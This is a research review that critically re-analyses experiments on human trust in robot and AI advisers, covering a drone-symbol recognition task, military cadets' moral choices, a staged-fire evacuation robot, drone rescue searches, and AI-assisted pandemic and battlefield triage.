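*Study* (2024), UC Merced's announcement of the results, overstates them in two ways. It reports that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper's figure is a share of decisions. Each participant faced six disagreements, and the average would be the same if everyone gave way in four of them or if two-thirds of people gave way every time and the rest never did. The announcement also says accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, without mentioning that this covers only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds, accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72% to about 63%.

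One of the online figures is doubtful. If first answers were about as accurate when the robot disagreed as in the other rounds, changing 67.3% of them at random would have left 45% correct. The reported figure is lower, at 41.3%, which would mean that participants abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the paper reports the opposite. Both results can be true only if at least 75% of first answers were right when the robot disagreed, well above the overall 65%.

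The type of robot made little difference. Physical presence had no significant effect in the laboratory. Online, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text box. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike interaction modestly increases trust. But with a little over 800 disagreements per robot, chance could easily produce gaps of three or four percentage points. The significant effect they report comes from comparing disagreements with agreements, and participants changed so few answers after the robot agreed that a handful of cases could have produced it. The similar rates suggest that the robot's face and remarks were not the main reason people changed their answers.

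### Was it overtrust?

The word "overtrust" implies that participants should have known better. They had some warning, since the robot said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. But nobody told them that its answers would be random, and the robot also said it was programmed for images like these, turned towards them as though it were watching, and agreed with them in the practice round.

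Participants had good reason to expect the robot to be better at remembering which of two symbols was on a picture a few seconds ago, since this is hard for a person and trivial for a computer with a camera. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9. They gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had done, but the ratings also predicted who deferred to the robot.

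Someone with those beliefs was right to defer. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the participant should expect the robot to be right in about 61% of their disagreements, and so should switch unless they are unusually sure of their answer. A participant who is close to guessing should switch even if the robot is only slightly better than chance.

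Holbrook and colleagues reply that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it contradicted them half the time. This is possible in principle. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) explain in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* that two people who judge independently and better than chance agree more often the more accurate they are, so agreement can reveal a good adviser even without feedback. Their participants could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones this way, but in one of the tasks they had 60 rounds with each adviser.

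Twelve rounds are too few for a participant to tell a reliable robot from a random one. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical laboratory participant about eight times, and the random robot agreed six times. Even the 90% robot would have agreed six times or fewer in about one in six sessions. A participant would also have had to keep count while memorising symbols.

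The laboratory participants were also better at telling right advice from wrong than the headline result suggests. The reported averages imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so about a third of their changes corrected a mistake. They would have done better by ignoring the robot, and in that sense they relied on it too much. But it is hard to call this automation bias, because the researchers had removed almost every way to recognise the bad advice.

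Seeing the evidence only briefly does not by itself make people defer too much to advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants saw moving dots for half a second, judged their direction and then received an artificial adviser's estimate. They had 54 rounds with each adviser and learned the right answer after every round. On a scale from 0 (keeping their own estimate) to 1 (adopting the adviser's), they gave advice an average weight of 0.36, when 0.5 would suit an adviser as accurate as themselves. With a more accurate adviser, their accuracy was 12 percentage points lower than if they had made the best use of its advice. A less accurate adviser did not reduce their accuracy. Feedback may explain why these participants were so much harder to mislead, but they were also estimating an angle, so they could move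 partway toward the advice.

Holbrook and colleagues recommend making people deliberate before they see an AI's advice. But their own participants had unlimited time to choose an answer and rate their confidence in it beforehand, and still deferred to the AI in most disagreements. Extra deliberation is unlikely to help much when the evidence has disappeared from the screen. The Australian cadets could still look at the person they were about to shoot, which may be why they behaved so differently.

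### The missing human adviser

Both experiments compared robots only with other robots, so they show that uncertain people follow a confident second opinion, but they cannot show whether people follow it because it comes from a machine. A participant who could not remember the symbol might have deferred just as often to a fellow student.

Other experiments suggest that a human adviser could have changed the result in either direction. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, asked 52 people which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. Participants changed their answers in 29.5% of disagreements, less than half the rate in Holbrook's online experiment. They did so more often when the adviser was supposedly a computer algorithm than a person. If the same preference applied to symbols on aerial images, a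 human partner would have changed fewer minds.

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026), 60 people played assistant doctors and received diagnoses from human and AI colleagues, all of whom were right two-thirds of the time. Participants treated both kinds of advice as similarly informative but gave the humans' advice some extra weight, which the researchers attribute to a social influence that the AI lacked. The difference disappeared in a second study, where the advisers differed in accuracy. On this evidence, a human partner who kept insisting on a different answer might have changed more minds than the robot did.

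A better version of the drone task would add a human adviser who gave the same random answers as the robot, along with a human and a robot that were usually right. If participants followed the random robot more than the random human, that would be evidence about trust in AI. If they followed good and bad advisers equally, it would show that they were poor at judging advice.

### Three months with an ethical mission assistant

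*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) compared a robot adviser with human advisers for US military cadets. The 62 cadets, whose average age was 19, spent three months of a strategy course working in a simulated command centre. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to a robot with a humanlike face and 21 to a human. Both kinds of adviser were called the Socially Intelligent and Ethical Mission Assistant and helped the cadets gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats.

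Afterwards, the cadets faced a dilemma about an imaginary war. They chose from five options:

| Option | Who dies | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

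Each cadet first chose alone. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended that they minimise civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and they chose a third time.

Unlike the gas scenario, this dilemma has no probabilities, so cadets can minimise deaths without calculating expected lives. The choice depends on how much more a civilian's life counts than a soldier's. Under option 1, 6 million soldiers die, and under option 5, 4 million civilians die, so the two are equally bad if one civilian counts as much as 1.5 soldiers. A cadet should choose option 1 if they give civilians more weight than that, and option 5 if they give them less.

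The rounded totals suggest that the middle options lie on a straight line between these extremes. If so, a compromise is never the single best choice for someone who weighs soldiers' lives against civilians' lives at a fixed ratio. Yet 61% of the cadets' first choices were compromises. Some cadets may have wanted soldiers and civilians to share the burden, and others may have avoided the extreme options. One cadet said that choosing to kill only civilians "would make me a monster".

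### How far the advice moved them

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, nearly all towards fewer total deaths, and the median choice rose from 2 to 3. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and the median fell back to 2. Every change at that stage was towards protecting civilians.

*Robots in the moral loop* describes 16 of the 30 as returning to their original position and the other 14 as integrating the advice into a lasting change. This is misleading, because in the whole sample only one cadet ended up more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, while 19 ended up less willing. So at least 13 of the 14 lasting changes went against the first recommendation and towards the second. The first recommendation had very little lasting effect.

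The researchers call the return a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. The cadets' preferences probably played a part, since most leaned towards protecting civilians before receiving any advice. But the recommendations always came in the same order, so the second could have had more influence because it came last or because it was more appealing. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice. Cadets who received the same question again with a new recommendation may have guessed that the researchers expected a different answer.

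The robot and the human had almost identical effects:

| | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after the first recommendation | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Of these, changed again after the second | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Median choice: first, second, third | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |

None of the differences between the two groups is significant, and the researchers conclude that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as humans. The sample is much too small to establish this. The difference in the first row is about one percentage point, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25 points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was at least about 35 points, such as 48% against 83%.

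The paper reports no power analysis. It mentions plans for equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, but gives no results for them. The planned margin was 0.75 points on the five-point scale. Only half the cadets changed their answers at all, so the average shift may not have been much larger than that margin. One adviser could therefore have been far more persuasive than the other and still have met the test's criterion for equivalence.

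The advice also differed less than one might expect after three months of teamwork. Both assistants gave it in writing, so when the cadets made their decision, they saw the same text from a different source. One cadet with a human assistant could not remember who it was. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear what the long collaboration contributed, because no cadets received the advice from an assistant they had just met.

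The cadets' written explanations suggest that the source mattered. Several who had worked with the robot doubted its moral competence, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." One cadet called the human an idiot, but nobody doubted his moral competence. The Zurich participants also placed less moral trust in the AI, but the difference did not show up in the choices in either experiment.

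The paper also reports that cadets mentioned trusting the assistant significantly less often after the second recommendation, but the counts by theme do not support this. Mentions fell from 11 to 6 across both groups, a drop too small to be significant in the test the researchers used. Their test statistics for two other themes, minimising deaths and protecting civilians, are also larger than the counts can produce, although those changes could still be significant.

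### A disputed fact and a disputed value

When Holbrook's robot disagreed with a participant, they disagreed about a fact, namely which symbol had been on an image. A participant who believed that the robot had a better memory therefore had a reason to accept its answer. The cadets' assistant gave them no new facts, because they could already see how many people would die under each option. It only recommended which deaths to minimise.

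A cadet could follow that recommendation without deferring to anyone. One cadet explained a change by saying that the new choice had "the lowest number of total deaths among the given options." The advice may have drawn this cadet's attention to the number of deaths, which the cadet then weighed independently. Holbrook's participants could not check the robot's claim in the same way, because the image had reappeared without its symbol.

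The rates of change, 58% and 67% for the fact and 48% for the value, measure different things. Changing an answer about a symbol meant adopting the opposite view, while changing an answer about the value could mean moving one step on a five-point scale. Some cadets had also chosen option 5 before the assistant recommended it, so they could not move towards it. The paper's description of the first choices implies that there may have been up to 12 of them. Leaving out 12 cadets would raise the rate for the value to about 60%.

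The Zurich researchers had assumed that the source of advice would matter more when the dispute is about values. Colombatto and Fleming found that people thought an AI was more confident than a human in perceptual and general-knowledge tasks, even when both behaved identically, but this difference disappeared overall when the task was naming the emotion on a face. The cadets' equal response to robot and human fits this pattern, but the sample was too small to rule out a fairly large preference for either one.

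Overtrust is also harder to define for value judgements, because there are no agreed right answers for a cadet to abandon. Giving cadets opposing recommendations partly avoids this problem, because a cadet with a settled view should not move towards both. Most of those who moved the first time moved towards both, which suggests that they had no firm view or were responding to the request to choose again.

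In a real strike, a single recommendation can raise both kinds of dispute. A software recommendation to attack may imply that the people in a building are enemies, that killing them is worth the civilian deaths, or both. An officer who cannot see the evidence may have to take the identification on trust, as Holbrook's participants did, but has no similar reason to accept the judgment about civilian deaths.

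## Evacuation, search and triage

People leaving a burning building may have to take directions on trust, because they cannot see whether the exit ahead is clear. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to find out whether people would follow a robot that they had just watched get lost. Later work on evacuation robots still starts from this experiment.

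### A guide robot in a staged fire

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which 42 volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. There they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know the real purpose of the study. A hidden researcher steered the robot. With some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

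The researchers then released artificial smoke, which filled the hallway the volunteers had come through and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the door they had used to enter the building.

All 26 participants in the main comparison followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. With only 13 people in the faulty-robot group, the true rate of following could be anywhere from about 75% to 100%, so the earlier mistakes might deter a few people in a larger sample. Other volunteers saw the robot make obvious errors during the emergency itself and questioned its directions, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

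The blocked-room condition is better evidence of overtrust than the main comparison, where the robot pointed to a real exit and people who went back the way they came would have walked into the smoke. Some would probably have headed for the back of the building even without the robot. A group with no robot would have shown how many, and a group with a human guide would have shown whether people trusted the robot more than they would trust a person.

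Robinette and colleagues expected people to abandon the faulty robot, as participants had in earlier computer simulations. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that feeling in real danger may also increase trust, or that people may use the robot to share the blame for a bad outcome. Sharing blame seems a more likely motive for an officer approving a strike than for someone fleeing a fire, who will suffer the consequences whoever is to blame.

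Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, participants chose between an outing and a dull drive to check on the cat. As the robot kept working, their trust rose quickly and they checked less. Demonstrations and other people's reports had little lasting effect compared with participants' own experience. The volunteers in the staged fire, by contrast, seemed to disregard their own experience. They may have thought that finding a conference room and finding a fire exit were different tasks, especially since the robot's label mentioned only the exit.

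### Later evacuation experiments

Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, simulated an emergency online, where they could test many more people. Each of 480 participants followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot made a pointless figure-of-eight detour around an office. An emergency then began, and participants had 40 seconds to find an exit. Either one robot led them all the way, or a series of stationary robots pointed them from one to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

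| Share who followed the robot's directions | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot led the way, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot led the way, crowd ran the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots pointed the way, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots pointed the way, crowd ran the other way | 2% | 3% |

The earlier mistake mattered most when a robot led the way and a crowd offered an alternative. The condition with a leading robot and no crowd most closely matches the staged fire. In that condition, the drop from 75% to 60% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08), so it does not clearly contradict the finding that people overlook a robot's mistakes.

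The real-building and online experiments do differ in how many people followed the robot at all. If only 60% of people would follow a faulty robot in a real building, all 13 participants would do so in fewer than one in 700 experiments. The online participants were in no danger. Those who had not reached the robot's corridor after 40 seconds counted as not following it. Just before the emergency, they also had to judge the robot's performance and give their reasons, which may have reminded them of its mistake.

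Wagner (2021) writes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that physical experiments to check such simulations have had "mixed results". He argues that people react as they would in an emergency only if they believe they may be in danger. That belief is hard to create safely, and word that the fire is fake can spread quickly on a campus. Virtual reality might be a compromise, but *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* notes that no earlier study had checked whether people respond to a robot's guidance in virtual reality as they do in the real world.

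People have also followed robots at high rates in real buildings. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm while 112 people were taking part in what they thought was a different experiment. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed it. That percentage matches 101 of 106 people, so the researchers apparently excluded a few. In the same team's *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a robot led 14 people to a cubicle. After the alarm, it moved towards the more distant of two exits, and 12 of them followed it.

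Neither account mentions any earlier mistake by the robot, so these experiments do not repeat the 2016 finding that people in a physical emergency follow a robot they have just seen fail. The evidence for that finding still comes mainly from 13 people. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) adds that the influence of people's attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and the robot's humanlike appearance remains speculative.

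Wagner wants evacuation robots to behave like authority figures, because the hardest part of an evacuation is often getting people to leave. Six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993, some people were still at their desks. But if people leave because they don't stop to question a commanding robot, they will also be slow to notice when it is wrong. Wagner therefore adds that nobody should deploy such a robot without showing that it will do no harm.

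### Searching for survivors with four or eight drones

Rescuers who search for survivors have more opportunity to judge advice because they receive it repeatedly. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which 28 people searched Houston after a tornado. Eleven had served in the military, and five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. They drew routes for their drones on a map, located survivors and delivered water, food or medical supplies. Survivors in critical need died if the right supplies did not arrive within two minutes.

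Software listed recommended routes for the deliveries. Good recommendations took a drone carrying supplies directly to a survivor who needed them, while poor ones might take it outside the search area or through smoke that could damage it. The quality switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could inspect each route before deciding, or accept or reject the whole list unread. Rejecting the list dismissed every route, and accepting it made the software pick one at random. Ignored recommendations had no effect, so participants had operational control, although Hartzler and colleagues describe them as supervising the drones.

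Each participant flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. They rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5 and could change the rating at any time by pressing a key. This avoids a weakness of the Zurich experiment, in which participants rated their trust only after all the decisions.

Trust depended on the quality of the early advice. During the first three minutes, it averaged 2.98 when the recommendations were good and 2.66 when they were poor. The number of drones made no significant difference to trust or to how participants responded to recommendations, but participants found a smaller share of the survivors with eight drones (83%) than with four (91%).

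The missions with eight drones also covered almost twice the area, with the same 20 survivors spread more thinly, so the extra drones may not have caused the decline. These missions did not put participants under much more strain. Their average workload score rose from 50.6 to 57.3, which was not quite significant, and across all missions they read 81% of the sets of recommendations before responding. The experiment therefore cannot show how trust changes when an operator is too busy to check the recommendations.

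Hartzler and colleagues also found signs of a lasting first impression, as participants accepted fewer good recommendations in missions that began with poor ones. However, good advice came in the first and third quarters of missions that began with it, and in the second and fourth quarters of the others. Participants may therefore have responded differently because they were at another stage of the search. To test for a first impression, the researchers could vary the advice only in the first three minutes and then give everyone the same advice.

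Participants were more likely to accept recommendations unread when they reported higher trust, but they accepted only 23 of 841 sets unread and rejected 96 unread. Trust may have been low partly because the software planned each route from the drone's position at that moment. If the participant accepted the route later, the drone first flew back to that position. Delay therefore made even good advice worse, which would also make good and poor advice harder to tell apart.

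### An AI that advises, shares the work or triages alone

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment and, when resources are short, deciding who can receive it. In Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, 21 people without medical training played a hospital doctor during a pandemic, with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited capacity for home treatment. The experiment ran in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration care.

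Each participant triaged four series of 16 patients, under different arrangements:

- Alone: the participant made every decision without AI.
- Advice: the AI showed statistics about earlier patients and recommended a treatment, and the participant decided.
- Delegation: the participant assigned some patients to the AI and triaged the rest.
- Autonomy: the AI triaged every patient, following rules set in advance.

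Before working with the AI, participants said whether age, sex, marital status and profession should affect who got a scarce bed. In the delegation and autonomy conditions, the AI used these answers to score patients. It gave 1 to 3 points for symptom severity, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and the four social factors. Patients with at least 3 points went to intensive care, those with at least 2 went to a ward, and the others went home. If no suitable bed was free, the patient received the next lower level of care.

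The researchers give the example of a participant who favours older people, women, married people and healthcare workers. Two patients both have moderate symptoms and low fitness, but the AI assigns them different care entirely because of the participant's stated priorities. A single, 28-year-old male librarian scores 1.2 and goes home, while a married, 62-year-old nurse scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed.

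Patients kept arriving and could get worse or die while they waited, but individual decisions had no fixed deadline. Participants said afterwards that they had not felt too much time pressure. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of scarcity than about those of time pressure.

### Felt control, moral load and the guidelines

The abstract reports that participants "were able to exercise more control" with advice or delegation, but their ratings of control did not differ significantly between the four arrangements (p ≈ 0.10), and neither did their contentment with the decisions. The control ratings are also hard to interpret because participants were rating their overview of the patients, the time pressure, and whether the decisions were appropriate and had distributed care well. As Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, someone could be pleased with how the AI distributed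 the beds while having no control over it.

Moral load, the effort and discomfort of making moral choices, was lowest under autonomy, when the AI triaged alone. The differences from advice and delegation are fairly robust, but the difference from working alone would not remain significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons. Participants also liked the task least under autonomy, and several said they felt less involved. The lower load was to be expected, because the questionnaire included statements such as "I felt uncomfortable with some of my choices", and participants made no choices during the triage under autonomy.

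To measure compliance with the ethical guidelines, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged in advance which treatments would be acceptable for each patient. Overall, 54% of decisions complied. Compliance was highest with delegation, followed by advice. It was lowest when participants worked alone, and autonomy did no better than that.

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that compliance is best when the human has the final word, but participants working alone had the final word on everything and complied least. Lack of practice may explain part of that result, since everyone worked alone first and only the other three arrangements came in random order. The better results with delegation and advice could also come from combining a person with a program, regardless of who has the final word.

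The AI's rules also put it at a disadvantage under autonomy because they assigned beds to patients in order of arrival. A person could look ahead and put a severely ill but fit patient on a ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse off. The researchers believe many participants did this but cannot confirm it from the data. A program that planned ahead might have done much better without giving the human any more control.

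The most simulated patients survived when the AI advised, significantly more than with delegation, although delegation had the best compliance with the guidelines. The nurse had judged each patient without knowing how many beds were left, so keeping a bed free for a later patient could count as a violation. The survival figures are also limited because they come from a health model that the researchers do not claim is medically valid.

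The researchers also tried to measure whether decisions matched participants' own moral values, and found no relationship under any arrangement. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was −0.14 even under autonomy, where the AI's scores included those values. Since the measure did not detect values built into the program, it is unlikely to detect them in a person's decisions, and the researchers agree that it was not sensitive enough.

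### Where the veto would fit

This experiment is directly relevant to operational and supervisory control because the same people did the same task while the power to decide shifted from them to the AI. The arrangements differ in what happens if the participant does nothing. When the AI gives advice, the patient waits, as is usual under operational control. When the participant delegates patients to the AI, it treats those patients and the others wait. When the AI is autonomous, it treats everyone.

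In the last arrangement, which the researchers call "supervised autonomy", participants could not veto a decision during the task, so it is not supervisory control in the sense used here. They could influence the AI only through the priorities they had stated beforehand. Delegation gave them something closer to a veto. If a shortage of beds forced the AI to give a patient less care than it would otherwise have assigned, it alerted the participant, who could take the patient back. It also returned patients whose scores were too close to separate. Participants therefore handled many of the hardest cases, which may be why delegation produced the best compliance.

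The study did not test a fifth arrangement, between advice and autonomy, in which the AI's choice for each patient would go ahead after a short delay unless the participant changed it. Comparing this arrangement with advice would test approval against vetoes more cleanly than the reconnaissance experiment did, provided that the screen and the AI's recommendations stayed the same. The study also did not measure trust, which the researchers recommend doing in future. Participants may have trusted the AI equally under all the arrangements, or much less when they could not correct it.

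### The battlefield triage trials of October 2025

British and American researchers have also studied whether military medics would hand decisions to someone who shares their priorities. The trials used methods from In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that investigates whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that is aligned with them personally. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, led the work, and its announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, describes trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire.

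The medics first worked through desktop scenarios with no correct answer, which showed how much weight they gave to the length of a patient's life, its quality, whether the patient was an attacker or a victim, and whether the patient came from a similar military background. They then faced mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched theirs or did not, and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

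Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results from the trials or from In the Moment. In the UK Defence Journal, Langford describes the analysis as ongoing.

Hiding the AI from medics helps isolate the effect of shared priorities, because their general opinion of AI could otherwise influence their answers. But the design cannot show whether medics would delegate to an AI that they recognised as one. Telling a random half of them in advance that they were dealing with an AI would answer both questions, because the researchers could compare the effect of shared priorities with and without that knowledge.

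Delegating also requires more trust than taking advice or holding a veto, because a medic who delegates has to predict how the delegate will treat patients who have not arrived yet. Shared priorities help the medic predict this, even when the two people think equally highly of each other's skills.

### Why shared priorities could increase trust

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) studied how such an effect could work. In the task, a soldier searches a series of buildings that may contain a threat. At each one, a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, but the human always decides. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes extra time, so the right choice depends on how much health matters compared with time.

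In their computer simulation, an unprotected encounter with a threat costs 10 units of health, and using the vehicle costs 10 units of time. Let w be the weight on health, 1 − w the weight on time, and p the probability of a threat. Using the vehicle is worthwhile when

10pw > 10(1 − w), or p > (1 − w)/w

Someone with w = 0.7 should use the vehicle when the chance of a threat exceeds 43%. A robot with w = 0.5 recommends the vehicle only when a threat is certain. If the chance is 60% and both have that figure, they will disagree even though neither has made a mistake, as can happen in the gas-mask scenario.

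The simulated person's trust rises when a recommendation turns out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by that person's own weights, and falls otherwise. Suppose the robot never recommends the vehicle. The person with w = 0.7 will regret its advice only at buildings that turn out to contain a threat, so most of the advice looks good if 30% of the buildings contain one and bad if 70% do. This explains why different priorities damaged trust in the simulation mainly when the risk was high. Because the researchers built the rule for updating trust into the model, this result is not evidence about people.

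Shared priorities did not always produce trust in the simulation either. When the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, the robot often recommended protection at buildings that turned out to be empty. The person judged the advice by the outcome, so it looked like a waste of time, even though it had been sensible given what both of them knew.

### The test with 24 students

Bhat and colleagues then tested the idea on 24 students at the University of Michigan. Each student completed three missions of 40 buildings, 23 of which contained a threat, with a limit of 25 minutes per mission. One robot assumed that the student shared its priorities. A second learned the student's priorities but still based its recommendations on its own. A third learned the student's priorities and adopted them. The students did not know which robot they had.

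The robot has to allow for trust when it learns someone's priorities, because a person may follow advice without agreeing with it. Suppose the robot advises against the vehicle. A hurried person would make the same choice unaided 90% of the time, and a cautious person 10% of the time. If each follows the robot out of trust in 60% of cases and otherwise chooses as they would unaided, the hurried person accepts the advice 96% of the time and the cautious person 64%. The robot therefore learns more from a rejection, which is nine times as likely from the cautious person, than from an acceptance, which is only 1.5 times as likely from the hurried one.

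| | Did not learn priorities | Learned but did not adopt them | Learned and adopted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload score | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Students placed significantly more trust in the robot that adopted their priorities, followed more of its recommendations and reported less workload. The robot that learned their priorities without adopting them produced almost none of these benefits, so the benefits came from the advice. The researchers scored performance by each student's own priorities and found no significant difference.

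The students may not have noticed that the robot shared their values. It kept recommending what they were about to do anyway, so they may have concluded that it was good at its job. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the higher trust came from the greater agreement. To separate the effect of shared values from that of perceived competence, an experiment could include one robot that states the student's priorities but sometimes misjudges the threat, and another that judges threats well but openly prioritizes speed. The capacity and moral scores of the trust questionnaire could then show which kind of trust had changed.

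In the battlefield trials, a medic who approved of a lead medic's decisions could also have been responding to either shared values or apparent skill. The medics had no score showing which decisions were right, so whether they agreed with the decisions may have been their only sign of the lead medic's skill.

Matching an AI to one person also reproduces that person's faults. Bhat and colleagues warn that an individual's values may not be the best ones for the task. If a medic tends to favour casualties from a similar military background, the medic may trust an AI with the same tendency because its recommendations never conflict with that preference. The recommendations of an AI that treated casualties more evenly would differ from the medic's more often, so it could seem less trustworthy, even if the medic's service would prefer its decisions.
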